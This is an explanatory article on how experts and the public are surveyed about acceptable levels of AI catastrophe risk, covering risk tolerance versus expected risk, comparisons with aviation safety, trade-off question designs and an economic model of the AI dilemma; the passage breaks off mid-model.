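# Surveys of Acceptable Levels of AI Catastrophe Risk Among Experts and the Public

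## What it means to ask how much AI risk is acceptable

Some AI researchers and company leaders think that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, an event that kills a very large number of people and at worst everyone. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that forecasters with proven records in prediction tournaments put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% to 12%, while AI researchers and company heads put it at 2% to 25%. Many people also expect AI to cure diseases and make the world much richer. Someone has to decide how much danger those gains are worth, and survey researchers have begun to ask the public as well as specialists.

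Reports of this work often confuse expected risk with risk tolerance. A person's expected risk, which people in the field often call p(doom), is the probability they assign to an AI catastrophe. Their risk tolerance is the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept, given stated benefits. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* collected judgements from more than 270 experts, including the probability of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if practical safety measures are in place. That question is well specified, but it measures expected risk, so the answers can't show how much risk the experts would accept.

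A hypothetical respondent, Anna, expects a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 but would accept only 0.1%, so she wants AI to become fifty times safer before anyone goes ahead with it. If new safety research lowered her estimate to 0.05%, she could support going ahead without any change in her tolerance. If instead her father fell ill with a disease that AI might cure, and she decided to accept a 1% risk, her tolerance would rise tenfold but her estimate would still be 5%.

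*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and a risk threshold as a point on that scale above which an AI system needs further safety measures. It notes that some scholars distinguish between "risk tolerance", "risk appetite" and "risk acceptance criteria", while others treat these terms as near synonyms. A tolerance belongs to a person and can differ from the threshold set by a rule. Someone with a tolerance of 0.1% can live under a government whose threshold is 1%, or one that has no threshold.

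### Five things the question must fix

In *Acceptable Risk*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1994) argues that people choose between courses of action and the risks that come with them, rather than accepting or rejecting risks in isolation. A driver who accepts the extra danger of overtaking a slow car does not necessarily accept that level of danger elsewhere. The same driver may delay the trip home until well after the bars close, if waiting is little trouble. Fischhoff therefore suggests dropping the phrase "acceptable level of risk". The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had reached a similar view when it reviewed the standards of government and independent bodies and found no fixed level of risk that was acceptable in all cases.

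A question about tolerance therefore has to specify the harm, the benefit, the alternative, the people who bear the risk, and the time span.

If a questionnaire mentions only a "catastrophe", one respondent may picture a pandemic that kills a million people while another pictures extinction, so an average of their answers combines answers about different events. Some surveys also count a permanent loss of human control over the future as a catastrophe, even if nobody dies.

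If the question leaves out the benefit, the only sensible answer is zero, because nobody has a reason to take a risk for nothing. Anna might accept the 0.1% risk in exchange for a cure for most cancers, but accept no risk for a better search engine.

The alternative could be no AI, the same AI later, or someone else's AI. A project with a 4% chance of catastrophe would add four percentage points of risk compared with a world without advanced AI, and three compared with waiting ten years for a version with a 1% chance. But if a rival is about to build a system with a 5% chance, and the project would displace it (a large assumption), going ahead would lower the total by one point. Marginal risk is the difference that one actor's decision makes to the total probability of catastrophe. In the last case, Anna could support the project and still think that a 4% risk is forty times too high.

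Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on who bears it, even when its size stays the same. Regulators may cap the risk from a factory's emissions at one in a million for a person who lives at its boundary for 70 years. Fischhoff points out that such a cap applies equally to a worker who chose to live by the gate for cheap housing and a short commute, and to a child whose parents could not afford to move when the plant arrived. He proposes that a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society, which is much harder to satisfy than a requirement that total benefits outweigh total risks. An AI catastrophe could fall on people who never used AI and on countries with no say in building it. Anna might accept a 1% risk for herself but refuse to impose a 0.1% risk on everyone else.

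Whether Anna counts as an opponent or a supporter can also depend on the unstated period her 0.1% limit covers. If it covers the whole period to 2100, the 5% risk she expects is far too high. If she means 0.1% a year, the limit compounds to about 7% by 2100, and the 5% she expects falls within it.

### Reading the numbers

A 5% risk is 1 in 20, a 0.1% risk is 1 in 1,000, and a one-in-a-million risk is 0.0001%. The largest is 50,000 times the smallest. With about eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million deaths on average (the probability times the number who would die), and a 0.1% chance amounts to eight million.

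The EPA uses one additional death per million people over a lifetime of exposure as a safety threshold for some factory discharges, according to Econlib, an economics website. The one-in-a-million figure comes from an attempt by the US Food and Drug Administration to find a number that was essentially zero. It is about the average person's risk of dying in any given hour. The figure does not translate directly to extinction. If eight billion people each ran a separate one-in-a-million risk, about 8,000 of them would die. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction gives each person the same odds, but either everyone dies or no one does.

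Forecasts of AI risk often run to a date such as 2100, while many safety standards are yearly. To convert, call the yearly risk r. The chance of getting through n years without a catastrophe is (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 1 − p, where p is the risk over the whole period, gives:

r = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

A 5% total risk over the 74 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100 is equivalent to a constant yearly risk of 1 − 0.95^(1/74), which is about 0.069%, or roughly 1 in 1,440. Dividing 5% by 74 gives nearly the same answer, but this method is inaccurate when the total risk is large.

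The formula holds only if the danger is the same every year, and few people who worry about AI believe it is. If the whole 5% falls in the ten years around the arrival of AI more capable than humans, the risk is about 0.5% in each of those years, seven times the figure above, and close to zero afterwards. Comparing AI risk with a risk per flight also requires choosing how many flights to count. Noetel sets forecasts that run to 2100 beside a 1 in 30 million risk of death per flight, and any ratio between the two depends on that choice.

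### Acceptable risk before AI

Engineers and psychologists debated acceptable risk decades before anyone surveyed the public on AI, and they developed two ways of determining it. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, proposed inferring it from people's behaviour. Starr assumed that society had already reached acceptable balances of benefit and cost through trial, error and correction, so accident statistics would show what risks people accept. Starr plotted death rates against estimated benefits and found that the public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Acceptable risk also seemed to grow with the cube of the benefit, so twice the benefit would justify eight times the risk.

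Otway and Cohen (1975) reanalysed Starr's data in *Revealed Preferences* and found that these relationships, which later writers sometimes cited as laws of human behaviour, were unreliable. The curve for involuntary risks was based on four points, and one of them, natural hazards, was placed arbitrarily because it had no assigned benefit. Without that point, the best fit had involuntary risk rising with the sixth power of benefit, while voluntary risk rose with a power of 1.8. These curves cross, so there is no constant factor of 1,000 between them. Starr had also valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but another reasonable calculation gave about $100. Otway and Cohen still thought that people accept a risk more readily when they can choose or control it, but doubted that anyone could quantify the difference from these data.

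The method's main weakness is its assumption that people understood the danger and chose to accept it. Accident records show how many people died, but not what people believed about the danger at the time or whether they had any real choice. There is no accident record for AI catastrophe. The nearest substitute is the behavior of people who build AI despite giving a high estimate of the risk, from which one can try to infer how much risk they tolerate.

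The other way is to ask people directly. Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues did so in a 1978 paper, "How Safe Is Safe Enough?", and *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study almost unchanged. In the original, members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands judged 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns. Some rated the risks and others the benefits. Everyone then marked each item as too risky, acceptable, or safer than it had to be, and wrote down how many times safer it should become or how many times riskier it could be. The instructions defined an acceptable level as one at which more safety would not be worth its cost. Dividing an item's perceived risk by how many times safer people wanted it to be gives its acceptable risk. In the repeat study, motor vehicles scored 50 for risk and people wanted them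 7.9 times safer, so their acceptable score was about 6.3.

In 1978 half of all judgements were that the item should be safer, 40% that its risk was acceptable and 10% that it could be riskier. People accepted somewhat more risk from things they thought beneficial, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.42 in the two groups. Drawing on this and later studies, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein conclude in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that voluntariness, which Starr had treated as central, matters alongside familiarity, control, fairness, knowledge of the risk and the potential to kill many people at once. Experts' judgements of risk follow the expected number of deaths a year, while lay people also give weight to catastrophic potential and threats to future generations. An AI catastrophe rates poorly on nearly all of these factors, so one would expect the public to accept less risk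 of one than of an ordinary hazard with the same average death toll.

The main weakness of asking people is that their answers vary with who is asked and how. Fox-Glassman and Weber analysed answers from 75 Americans they recruited online in 2013. Only 26% of judgements were now that an item should be safer, and the link between benefit and acceptable risk had disappeared. Some of the change may reflect real improvements in safety, and some may reflect differences between the two groups of participants. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, yet on average they were rated about as safe as they needed to be, perhaps because opposite answers cancelled out. The scores were also relative, so nobody in these studies had to name a probability of death they would accept. Researchers who study AI risk often ask for one, usually in a short questionnaire, but Fischhoff thinks that informed judgements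 about such trade-offs require intensive interviewing.

### Samples, weights and margins of error

A representative sample resembles the population in age, sex, education and other traits that might affect the answers. The Oregon League of Women Voters did not represent the United States well. Pollsters can partly correct a mismatch by weighting the answers. If a sample contains half as many young men as it should, they count each young man's answer twice. Weighting cannot correct for traits that nobody measured, such as worry about AI, which might make people more willing to take part.

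The margin of error measures how far a survey result may differ from the true figure because of who happened to be sampled. In October 2025, Roy Morgan (2025), an Australian polling company, surveyed 1,413 adults by text message and weighted the results. One in four said that AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades. For a simple random sample, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,413), or about 2.3 percentage points, so the true share probably lies between 23% and 27%. Weighting usually widens that range a little. The margin doesn't cover errors from people misreading the question, which are a serious problem when the question contains very small probabilities. A margin of error also has little meaning for expert surveys in which researchers invite a chosen list of people and only some respond, as is often the case. Schuett and colleagues,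 for example, invited 379 people, and 166 took part.

### The question types used for AI

Schuett and colleagues gave their experts 98 statements to agree or disagree with. This format can show how people think someone should set a limit, but not what that limit should be. To learn what people would tolerate, researchers have mostly used the approaches below. The Australian survey that Noetel describes combined the first three.

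- Comparison with a reference hazard, a familiar risk such as flying: how safe should AI be by that standard?
- A trade against benefits: what chance of catastrophe would you accept in return for, say, twenty more years of life?
- A trade against delay: would you wait ten years for advanced AI if that cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%?
- Preferred pace: should AI development speed up, slow down or stop? These questions usually contain no probability, so they bear on tolerance only indirectly.
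- Inference from conduct, which needs no tolerance question: if a person says the risk is 10% and carries on building, what must they be willing to accept?

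## Comparing AI with flying and other familiar risks

Most people have never put a number on a danger they would accept, and few could say whether 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million is closer to their limit. But many have flown, so a researcher can ask them whether AI should be as safe as flying, then use accident statistics to turn the answer into a number.

Comparing AI with a familiar risk works if the respondent and the researcher have roughly the same level of risk in mind, but they may not. Someone who wants AI to be as safe as flying may know only that crashes are rare. If she believes that a flight carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of death and the researcher records her answer as 1 in 30 million, the recorded limit is 300 times stricter than the one she meant.

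Commentators often compare AI risk with familiar risks such as flying. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) said almost nobody would tolerate that risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, and invited readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing such odds before takeoff. The claim that almost nobody would tolerate it is very likely true, but Axios cited no survey to support it.

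### The Australian survey

Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, reports that 94% of the 933 Australians in the university's Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) 2025 expect AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. The margin of error for a simple random sample of that size is about 1.5 percentage points, so sampling error can't explain the result.

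The University of Queensland compiled a technical report on 26 November 2025, according to its *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). This account relies on the university's own summaries, which do not give the exact wording of the question, the answer options, the recruitment method or the weighting. The methods of the first SARA survey, from early 2024, are better documented. The university recruited 1,141 adults from an online panel, with quotas for gender, age and state or territory. The researchers then estimated how people in each combination of sex, age, education and location would answer, and weighted each estimate by that group's share of the population in the census. They may have done the same in 2025.

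The missing answer options matter more than the missing sampling details. If the options were "less safe than flying", "as safe" and "safer", people without a firm view might well have chosen the middle one, and the researchers would have counted them among the 94%. If people instead had to agree or disagree with a statement, some would have agreed out of haste or politeness.

Another Australian poll shows how much the answer options can affect a result. Minderoo (2026), a charitable foundation that runs a campaign for safe AI, asked people which kind of AI rules they preferred. Strict rules were the choice of 36% when the options included a balanced approach, and of 69% when the only alternative was minimal rules.

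The phrase "safety standards" is also ambiguous. It could mean aviation's procedures, such as certifying aircraft before they fly and investigating every crash, or its results, such as its death rate. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, asked a question that was clearly about procedures and found that about 73% of US adults want AI regulated like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before deployment. People can want such testing without having any death rate in mind.

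Noetel interprets the 94% as being about results and compares it with aviation's record of about 150 deaths a year. The procedures do exist to keep people alive, and someone who asks for an airline's checks presumably wants a similar safety record. Still, the finding supports the policies Noetel recommends, including independent audits and incident reporting, more directly than it supports any particular number of deaths.

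### Where the 4,000 and the 30,000 come from

Noetel writes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than aviation according to expert forecasters, and 30,000 times riskier according to AI experts. The article does not show how these numbers were calculated. A reconstruction based on a forecasting tournament comes close to both, but the university's summaries do not confirm the reconstruction.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in the summer of 2022 and reported the results in 2023. Its questions about AI drew forecasts from 88 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions, and about 30 AI experts. Participants had to explain their forecasts in writing, and the organisers offered rewards for accuracy. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay a prize, so for distant dates the organisers used reciprocal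 scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of extinction. The AI experts' medians were 12% and 3%.

Extinction would kill eight billion people and a catastrophe at least 800 million. For the superforecasters, that gives:

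- Extinction: 0.38% × 8 billion = 30.4 million expected deaths
- Catastrophe: 2.13% × 800 million = 17 million expected deaths
- Total: 47.4 million, or about 616,000 a year over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100

Dividing 616,000 by aviation's 150 gives a ratio of about 4,100. The same steps with the AI experts' figures give 336 million expected deaths, or 4.36 million a year, and a ratio of about 29,000.

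Noetel also compares AI risk to five Dreamliners crashing every day. The superforecasters' total is about 1,690 deaths a day, or about 340 per aircraft, which is roughly what the largest Dreamliner carries. Because three figures match, the reconstruction is probably right or close to it.

The sum slightly overcounts deaths, because extinction would normally count as a catastrophe too and some deaths are included twice. Counting them once lowers the ratios to about 3,800 and 27,000. But 800 million deaths is only the minimum for a catastrophe under the tournament's definition, and a war or pandemic that killed half of humanity would add far more. "At least 4,000" is a fair summary of the superforecasters' numbers.

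Noetel's description of the forecasters is less accurate. The article attributes a range of 2% to 12% to people with proven track records in prediction tournaments. If the figures come from this tournament, only the 2% came from such people, and the 12% came from AI experts whom the organisers recruited for their knowledge of the field.

The forecasts also predate ChatGPT, but more recent ones fall in a similar range. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe of the same size by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Even leaving out deaths from extinction, these forecasts imply about 1,400 times as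 many deaths as aviation in the slow scenario and 7,200 times as many in the rapid one.

The ratio changes much more with the period it covers. Noetel describes five Dreamliners a day as the risk that Australians "currently face", but 616,000 expected deaths a year is an average over most of a century, and the superforecasters expected nearly all of the danger to come late in that period. For the years to 2030, they gave a 0.01% chance of catastrophe and a 0.0001% chance of extinction. This implies about 12,600 expected deaths a year, or one Dreamliner every ten days, and a ratio of roughly 84. The AI experts' ratio for the same years is still about 4,200.

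| Forecast | Chance of extinction | Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths a year | Multiple of aviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in 2022, to 2100 | 0.38% | 2.13% | 616,000 | 4,100 |
| AI experts in 2022, to 2100 | 3% | 12% | 4.36 million | 29,000 |
| Superforecasters in 2022, to 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 12,600 | 84 |
| AI experts in 2022, to 2030 | 0.02% | 0.35% | 629,000 | 4,200 |
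| Experts in 2026, slow progress, to 2100 | left out | 2% | 216,000 | 1,400 |
| Experts in 2026, rapid progress, to 2100 | left out | 10% | 1.08 million | 7,200 |

One can defend the long average because decisions made now may cause deaths in 2060, much as a badly designed reactor is dangerous from the day it is built. But then the claim is about where AI development is heading. The five daily crashes are a world total, and Australia's share by population would be about six crashes a year.

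### Flights, years and people

Noetel gives two figures for aviation safety, a 1 in 30 million risk of death per flight and about 150 deaths a year. These are consistent, since together they imply 4.5 billion passenger journeys a year, which is about right for the world's airlines. The ratios of 4,000 and 30,000 are based only on the yearly deaths.

The gap looks different when measured by the risk per flight, which is what matters to a person deciding whether to fly. Spread over eight billion people, 616,000 deaths a year give each person a 1 in 13,000 yearly risk of dying in an AI catastrophe, the same as the risk from taking 2,300 flights. AI is therefore 2,300 times as dangerous as flying for someone who flies once a year, and 23 times as dangerous for someone who flies a hundred times a year. The ratio of 4,000 applies to the average person, who takes about one flight every two years.

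The yearly death toll is the better measure for public policy. People can avoid the risk of flying by not flying, but avoiding AI products would not protect anyone from an AI catastrophe, so a government has to count everyone who might die.

Comparing expected deaths can still mislead, because deaths from flying and from AI follow such different patterns. Airline accidents kill some people in most years. By the superforecasters' estimates, AI will most probably never kill 10% of humanity within any five-year period, but it has a small chance of killing hundreds of millions of people or everyone. Lay people give extra weight to hazards that can kill many at once, so they would probably want AI's expected toll to be lower than aviation's. A standard of 150 deaths a year is therefore lenient for AI.

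Neil Thompson, who directs the research group MIT FutureTech, made a looser comparison in June 2026 when commenting on a three-round expert survey by MIT and the University of Queensland (Noetel, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The experts judged that 5 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030, even with practical safety measures. Thompson said that nuclear power and aviation would treat risks at that level as intolerable (UQ News, 2026). But the harms in the survey included financial losses and authoritarian takeover as well as physical injury, and aviation's safety record contains nothing comparable. Thompson is surely right about a 10% chance of mass death, but aviation offers no guide to whether a 10% chance of severe economic damage is acceptable.

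### Crash records and forecasts

A sceptic might reasonably reject a ratio between AI risk and aviation risk, because the two figures rest on different kinds of evidence. Aviation's death rate is based on billions of journeys and can be checked by counting crashes. No AI catastrophe has happened, so estimates of its expected toll depend entirely on judgement. In the tournament, superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of about eight, despite months of debate and financial incentives for accuracy. Axios points out that people in AI labs can use a 10% estimate as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

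But nuclear and aviation regulators also rely on modelled probabilities of failure, particularly for new designs that have no record, and no such record could ever be collected for human extinction. AI would also remain deadlier than flying even if the forecasts were far too high. The superforecasters' estimates for the century would have to be about 4,000 times too high for AI's expected yearly deaths to match aviation's, which would put the true chance of extinction by 2100 at around one in a million. If the estimates were 100 times too high, AI's expected yearly deaths would still be about 40 times aviation's.

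This defence doesn't work against someone who thinks the chance is effectively zero. Many Australians seem to think so, since three quarters of those in the Roy Morgan poll saw no risk of extinction from AI within two decades.

### Which AI did people have in mind?

That result also suggests that many of the 94% who want AI to be as safe as flying were not thinking about extinction. They may have pictured a chatbot that gives medical advice, or a self-driving car. The SARA questionnaire covered both everyday AI and advanced systems. Noetel reports answers about delays to advanced systems and about what stops people using AI, for which privacy was the top answer at 57%. What people pictured could have depended on whether the aviation question came with a definition or followed one of these topics.

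Everyday AI could conceivably pass a test that future systems fail. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and members of the public 35%. An event that killed 50 people would be about as deadly as a small airliner crash. Even if one happened every year, AI's death toll would be a third of aviation's. The ratios in the thousands come entirely from catastrophes, which the respondents may never have considered.

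People who want a chatbot to be as safe as an airline would probably want at least as much safety from a system that might kill everyone. The 94% therefore seems to be decent evidence that most Australians would reject a high risk of catastrophe, but it is much weaker evidence that their limit is 150 expected deaths a year.

### If the question had named another hazard

Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. If the researchers had asked whether AI should be as safe as driving, and 94% had again said yes, AI would have met that standard by the superforecasters' estimates, which make it about half as deadly as driving. By the AI experts' estimates, it would be less than four times as deadly. With the same forecasts, using aviation instead of driving as the benchmark makes AI's relative risk about 8,000 times higher.

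Perhaps fewer people would have agreed that AI need only be as safe as a car. A researcher could test this by asking half of a sample about flying and the other half about driving, but the Queensland summaries report no such test. In the first SARA, nine in ten Australians wanted a national body to regulate AI much as the Therapeutic Goods Administration regulates medicines. People may accept any respectable standard they are offered, but separate experiments are needed to test whether reference points bias their answers.

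There are still good reasons to prefer aviation as a comparison. Unlike drivers, airline passengers have almost no control over their safety, which is closer to most people's position with AI. Aviation also shows how safe a complex technology can become when regulators insist on it. But 150 deaths a year is the level the industry has achieved, not necessarily the most the public would accept. Passengers might keep flying if the toll were 500, or they might think 150 is too many.

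Taken literally, the aviation standard is also very strict. If extinction were the only danger, an expected toll of 150 deaths a year would allow a yearly extinction probability of about 1 in 53 million (150 divided by 8 billion), or about 1 in 690,000 over 77 years. Yet only half of SARA's respondents refused a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. If the other half would take that deal, at least 44% of the sample both demanded that AI be as safe as flying and accepted a risk thousands of times greater than that standard allows. Some of them may have weighed the benefits carefully, but it seems more likely that most did not know how safe flying is.

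### Has anyone asked the public directly?

No published poll from any country appears to have asked people for the highest chance of AI-caused extinction they would accept, without comparing it to another hazard. There is therefore no figure for how many people would say that no probability is acceptable, whatever the benefit. SARA's question about a 1% risk is the closest, but because the 1% was preset, someone who rejected it might accept a 0.9% risk or no risk at all.

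Many polls cover AI and extinction, but they measure expected risk or worry rather than the chance of extinction people would accept. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered US voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival in September 2026.

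An estimate that AI has zero chance of causing extinction is easy to confuse with a refusal to accept any chance of it, because a table of results could show a zero for both. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, by the research group Rethink Priorities, asked Americans for the percentage chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety, which had published a short public warning). From an earlier survey, the group estimated that 66% of the population considered extinction from AI "not at all likely". These people may be quite relaxed about AI, while someone who would accept no chance of extinction might want to shut the industry down.

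*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked American voters how likely AI was to cause human extinction in the next decade or two, and how large an impact extinction would have on society. It then asked whether the country should accelerate AI progress, maintain the current rate, slow it down or pause indefinitely. A voter who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and wants to maintain the current rate may tolerate a risk of at least 5%. But she may also think that a slowdown would fail, or that extinction is too far off to worry about. The survey needed one more question to separate these explanations and measure tolerance.

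Another approach is to measure people's general appetite for risk. *Support for AI Development* (2024) asked people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Each extra point went with an increase of about 0.2 points in agreement that AI development should continue, so people at opposite ends of the risk scale differed by about two points. This suggests that attitudes to risk shape attitudes to AI, although a correlation can't prove it. The correlation also doesn't show how large a risk anyone would take, and people who are willing to risk their own savings may not be willing to risk other people's lives.

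A direct question would also need a better answer scale than most polls use. The 2024 survey of American voters recorded likelihoods on a slider that started at zero and moved in steps of 1%. If a pollster used the same slider to ask about tolerance, a person who wanted AI to be as safe as flying could not enter her limit of 1 in 690,000, which is about 7,000 times smaller than the first step. She would have to leave the slider at zero, and the pollster would count her with those who would accept no risk at all. A list of familiar hazards, ordered by death rate and showing each rate, would let people choose a hazard such as flying or driving as their limit.

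## Trading extinction risk against cures, longer lives and wealth

Trade-off questions include what people would get in return for the risk, which a comparison with flying leaves out. The researcher names a benefit, attaches a probability of catastrophe to it, and varies that probability to find the highest one people will accept.

Medical researchers use this method to measure how much risk patients will accept for a treatment. In *Acceptable risks of treatments to prevent rheumatoid arthritis among first-degree relatives*, participants imagined that they had joint pain and a 60% chance of developing the disease within two years. A year of treatment would cut that chance to 20% but carried three risks. The researchers raised or lowered one risk at a time, holding the other two constant, until the participant's answer changed. Their term for risk tolerance is "maximum acceptable risk", meaning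 the highest risk a person would still take.

### Four ways to ask

The simplest design is a single yes-or-no question. On the website *Should we build ASI*, visitors vote on whether to build artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, given a 90% chance of utopia and a 10% chance that everyone dies. In the utopia, all diseases have cures, people live as long as they like, and everyone is richer than today's richest person. The vote shows whether a person would accept a 10% risk of extinction for that utopia, but not the highest risk they would accept. Anyone can vote on the site, so its voters aren't a representative sample of any country, but a pollster could ask such a sample the same question.

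In a rising ladder, one person considers a series of increasing risks. If Anna accepts a 0.01% risk and then a 0.1% risk in exchange for a cure for most cancers, but refuses 0.5%, the highest risk she would accept for that cure is between 0.1% and 0.5%. More rungs would narrow the range. *Different diseases, different needs* used a similar procedure to find the greatest risk that patients with rare inherited disorders would take for gene therapy instead of their usual care. The ladder is the most direct way to learn an individual's limit, but people may treat the first rung as a guide to what risk is normal. The same person could therefore give different limits on a ladder that starts at 0.001% and one that starts at 10%.

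Randomising the probability avoids that problem. Each respondent sees a single probability, which a computer picks at random. With 4,000 respondents and five probabilities, about 800 people would see each one, and the margin of error for each group would be about 3.5 percentage points. Plotting the share who accept the risk at each probability gives a curve, and the median tolerance is the probability at which the curve crosses 50%. This method requires a large sample and doesn't reveal any individual's limit.

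Discrete choice experiments ask people to choose between packages that differ in several ways at once, such as ten more years of life with a 1% risk or a cure for dementia with a 0.1% risk. From many such choices, researchers can estimate how much weight people give to each part. *A discrete choice experiment to explore patients' willingness to risk disease relapse* applied this method to people with psoriatic arthritis. Cutting the risk of relapse from 50% to 30% was worth 0.49 points on the preference scale, or about 0.0245 for each percentage point. Going from some nausea to none was worth 0.80 points, so patients would on average accept 32.6 percentage points more relapse risk to be free of it.

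This design can separate the value of a cure from the value of money, which a single question about a bundle cannot do. But its results can extend well beyond the data. The same calculation puts the acceptable extra relapse risk at 76.1 points for an improvement from severe nausea to some nausea, although the value per point comes from a range only 20 points wide. Using an AI survey that offered risks of 1% and 5% to value a one-in-a-million risk would be a worse extrapolation.

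Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022), in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)*, point out another problem with measuring acceptable risk. Researchers usually calculate the maximum acceptable level of one risk while holding the others fixed, but a patient has to accept all the risks of a treatment together. AI also carries several risks at once. Someone might accept a 1% chance of extinction for a cure for cancer if there were no other risks, but refuse the same 1% if it came with a 10% chance of permanent dictatorship.

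### The Australian 1% question

Noetel reports that half of the respondents to SARA's simple trade-off question refused a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life. The margin of sampling error was about three percentage points.

Most people who would refuse a 1% risk would presumably also refuse a 2% risk for the same benefits. The result therefore supports part of Noetel's claim that AI poses far more risk than the public will tolerate, even on the lowest expert estimate of 2%. At least half of Australians would reject that level of risk for those benefits. For the rest, the survey does not show the highest risk they would accept. The published figure would be the same whether they would all have stopped at 1.5% or all accepted 30%.

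The half who did not refuse a 1% risk did not necessarily accept it, because some may have chosen "not sure" if the questionnaire offered that option. If all of them did accept it, the median tolerance is about 1%, but only for this pair of benefits and for whatever the respondents took "catastrophic" to mean.

People who refuse 20 extra years of life at a 1% risk of extinction are considering more than how long they can expect to live. A 45-year-old who expects to live another 40 years and cares only about how long she lives would accept, because the deal gives her a 99% chance of 60 more years, or 59.4 on average. She would come out ahead at any risk of death below G / (L + G), where L is the number of years she has left without the deal and G is the number she would gain. For her, that threshold is 20/60, or one in three. For a 75-year-old with 12 years left, it is 62%. If the catastrophe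 killed only some people, the deal would be even better for both of them, because each would be less likely to die.

### Do people want what AI promises?

They may not want the benefits very much. No published survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have offered different benefits to different people at the same level of AI risk, so nobody knows how much more risk people would accept for a cure for cancer than for a tenfold rise in income. A few polls have asked about the benefits alone.

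The most useful results are in *my hobby running deranged surveys*, a post on the LessWrong forum whose author paid a polling company to put unusual questions to Americans online, a few hundred at a time, from early 2025. Asked whether they would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth, with the right to change their minds, 66% said yes, 14% said no and 20% were unsure. Wealth had less support, with 51% saying the world would be better if everyone could work on whatever they wanted, for as long as they wanted, and still live well, with robots doing the rest. When the author changed the wording so that goods appeared by magic and came from nobody else, support fell to 38%. A plainer version, in which everyone earns ten times as much after inflation, had 39% in favour and 19% against.

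These results suggest that people would accept more extinction risk for long life than for abundance, but the questions aren't directly comparable. The one about living forever concerned the respondent's own choice, while the others concerned whether the world would be better. One reader of the post suggested that people might like an option for themselves and still doubt that everyone should have it.

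In the Future of Life Institute's survey of US adults, creating abundance was one of the top reasons for developing advanced AI, along with solving major social and scientific problems. But if a third of people won't say yes to endless youth even when it carries no risk, some of those who refuse it at a 1% risk are refusing for other reasons. A trade-off survey should first offer the benefit with no risk attached, and SARA's published results include no such question. When the LessWrong author asked about building superintelligent AI without promising any benefit, 6% thought it a good idea and 75% a bad one.

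### What a consistent chooser would accept

Economists can work out what risk someone with stable preferences ought to accept, which gives the survey answers something to stand beside. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, does this for AI. In the simpler of two models, society decides how many years, T, to run a powerful AI. The AI makes consumption per person grow at a yearly rate g, but in each year there is also a probability δ (delta) that it kills everyone. If c0 is consumption today, then after T years:

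- Consumption: c = c0 × e^(gT)
- Probability that humanity has survived: S = e^(−δT)

For simplicity, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount forever. Running the AI for one more year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. With growth of 10% and a 1% risk, the expected loss is 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, and the gain is 10%. Society should go ahead.

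As people get richer, another dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises until it reaches g/δ and the gamble stops being worth it. How fast it rises depends on γ (gamma), the coefficient of risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. If γ is 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing however rich they already are. If γ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling that no amount of money can lift. Setting today's consumption to 1 and today's v to 6 gives:

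- For γ = 1: v(c) = 6 + ln c
- For γ = 2: v(c) = 7c − 1

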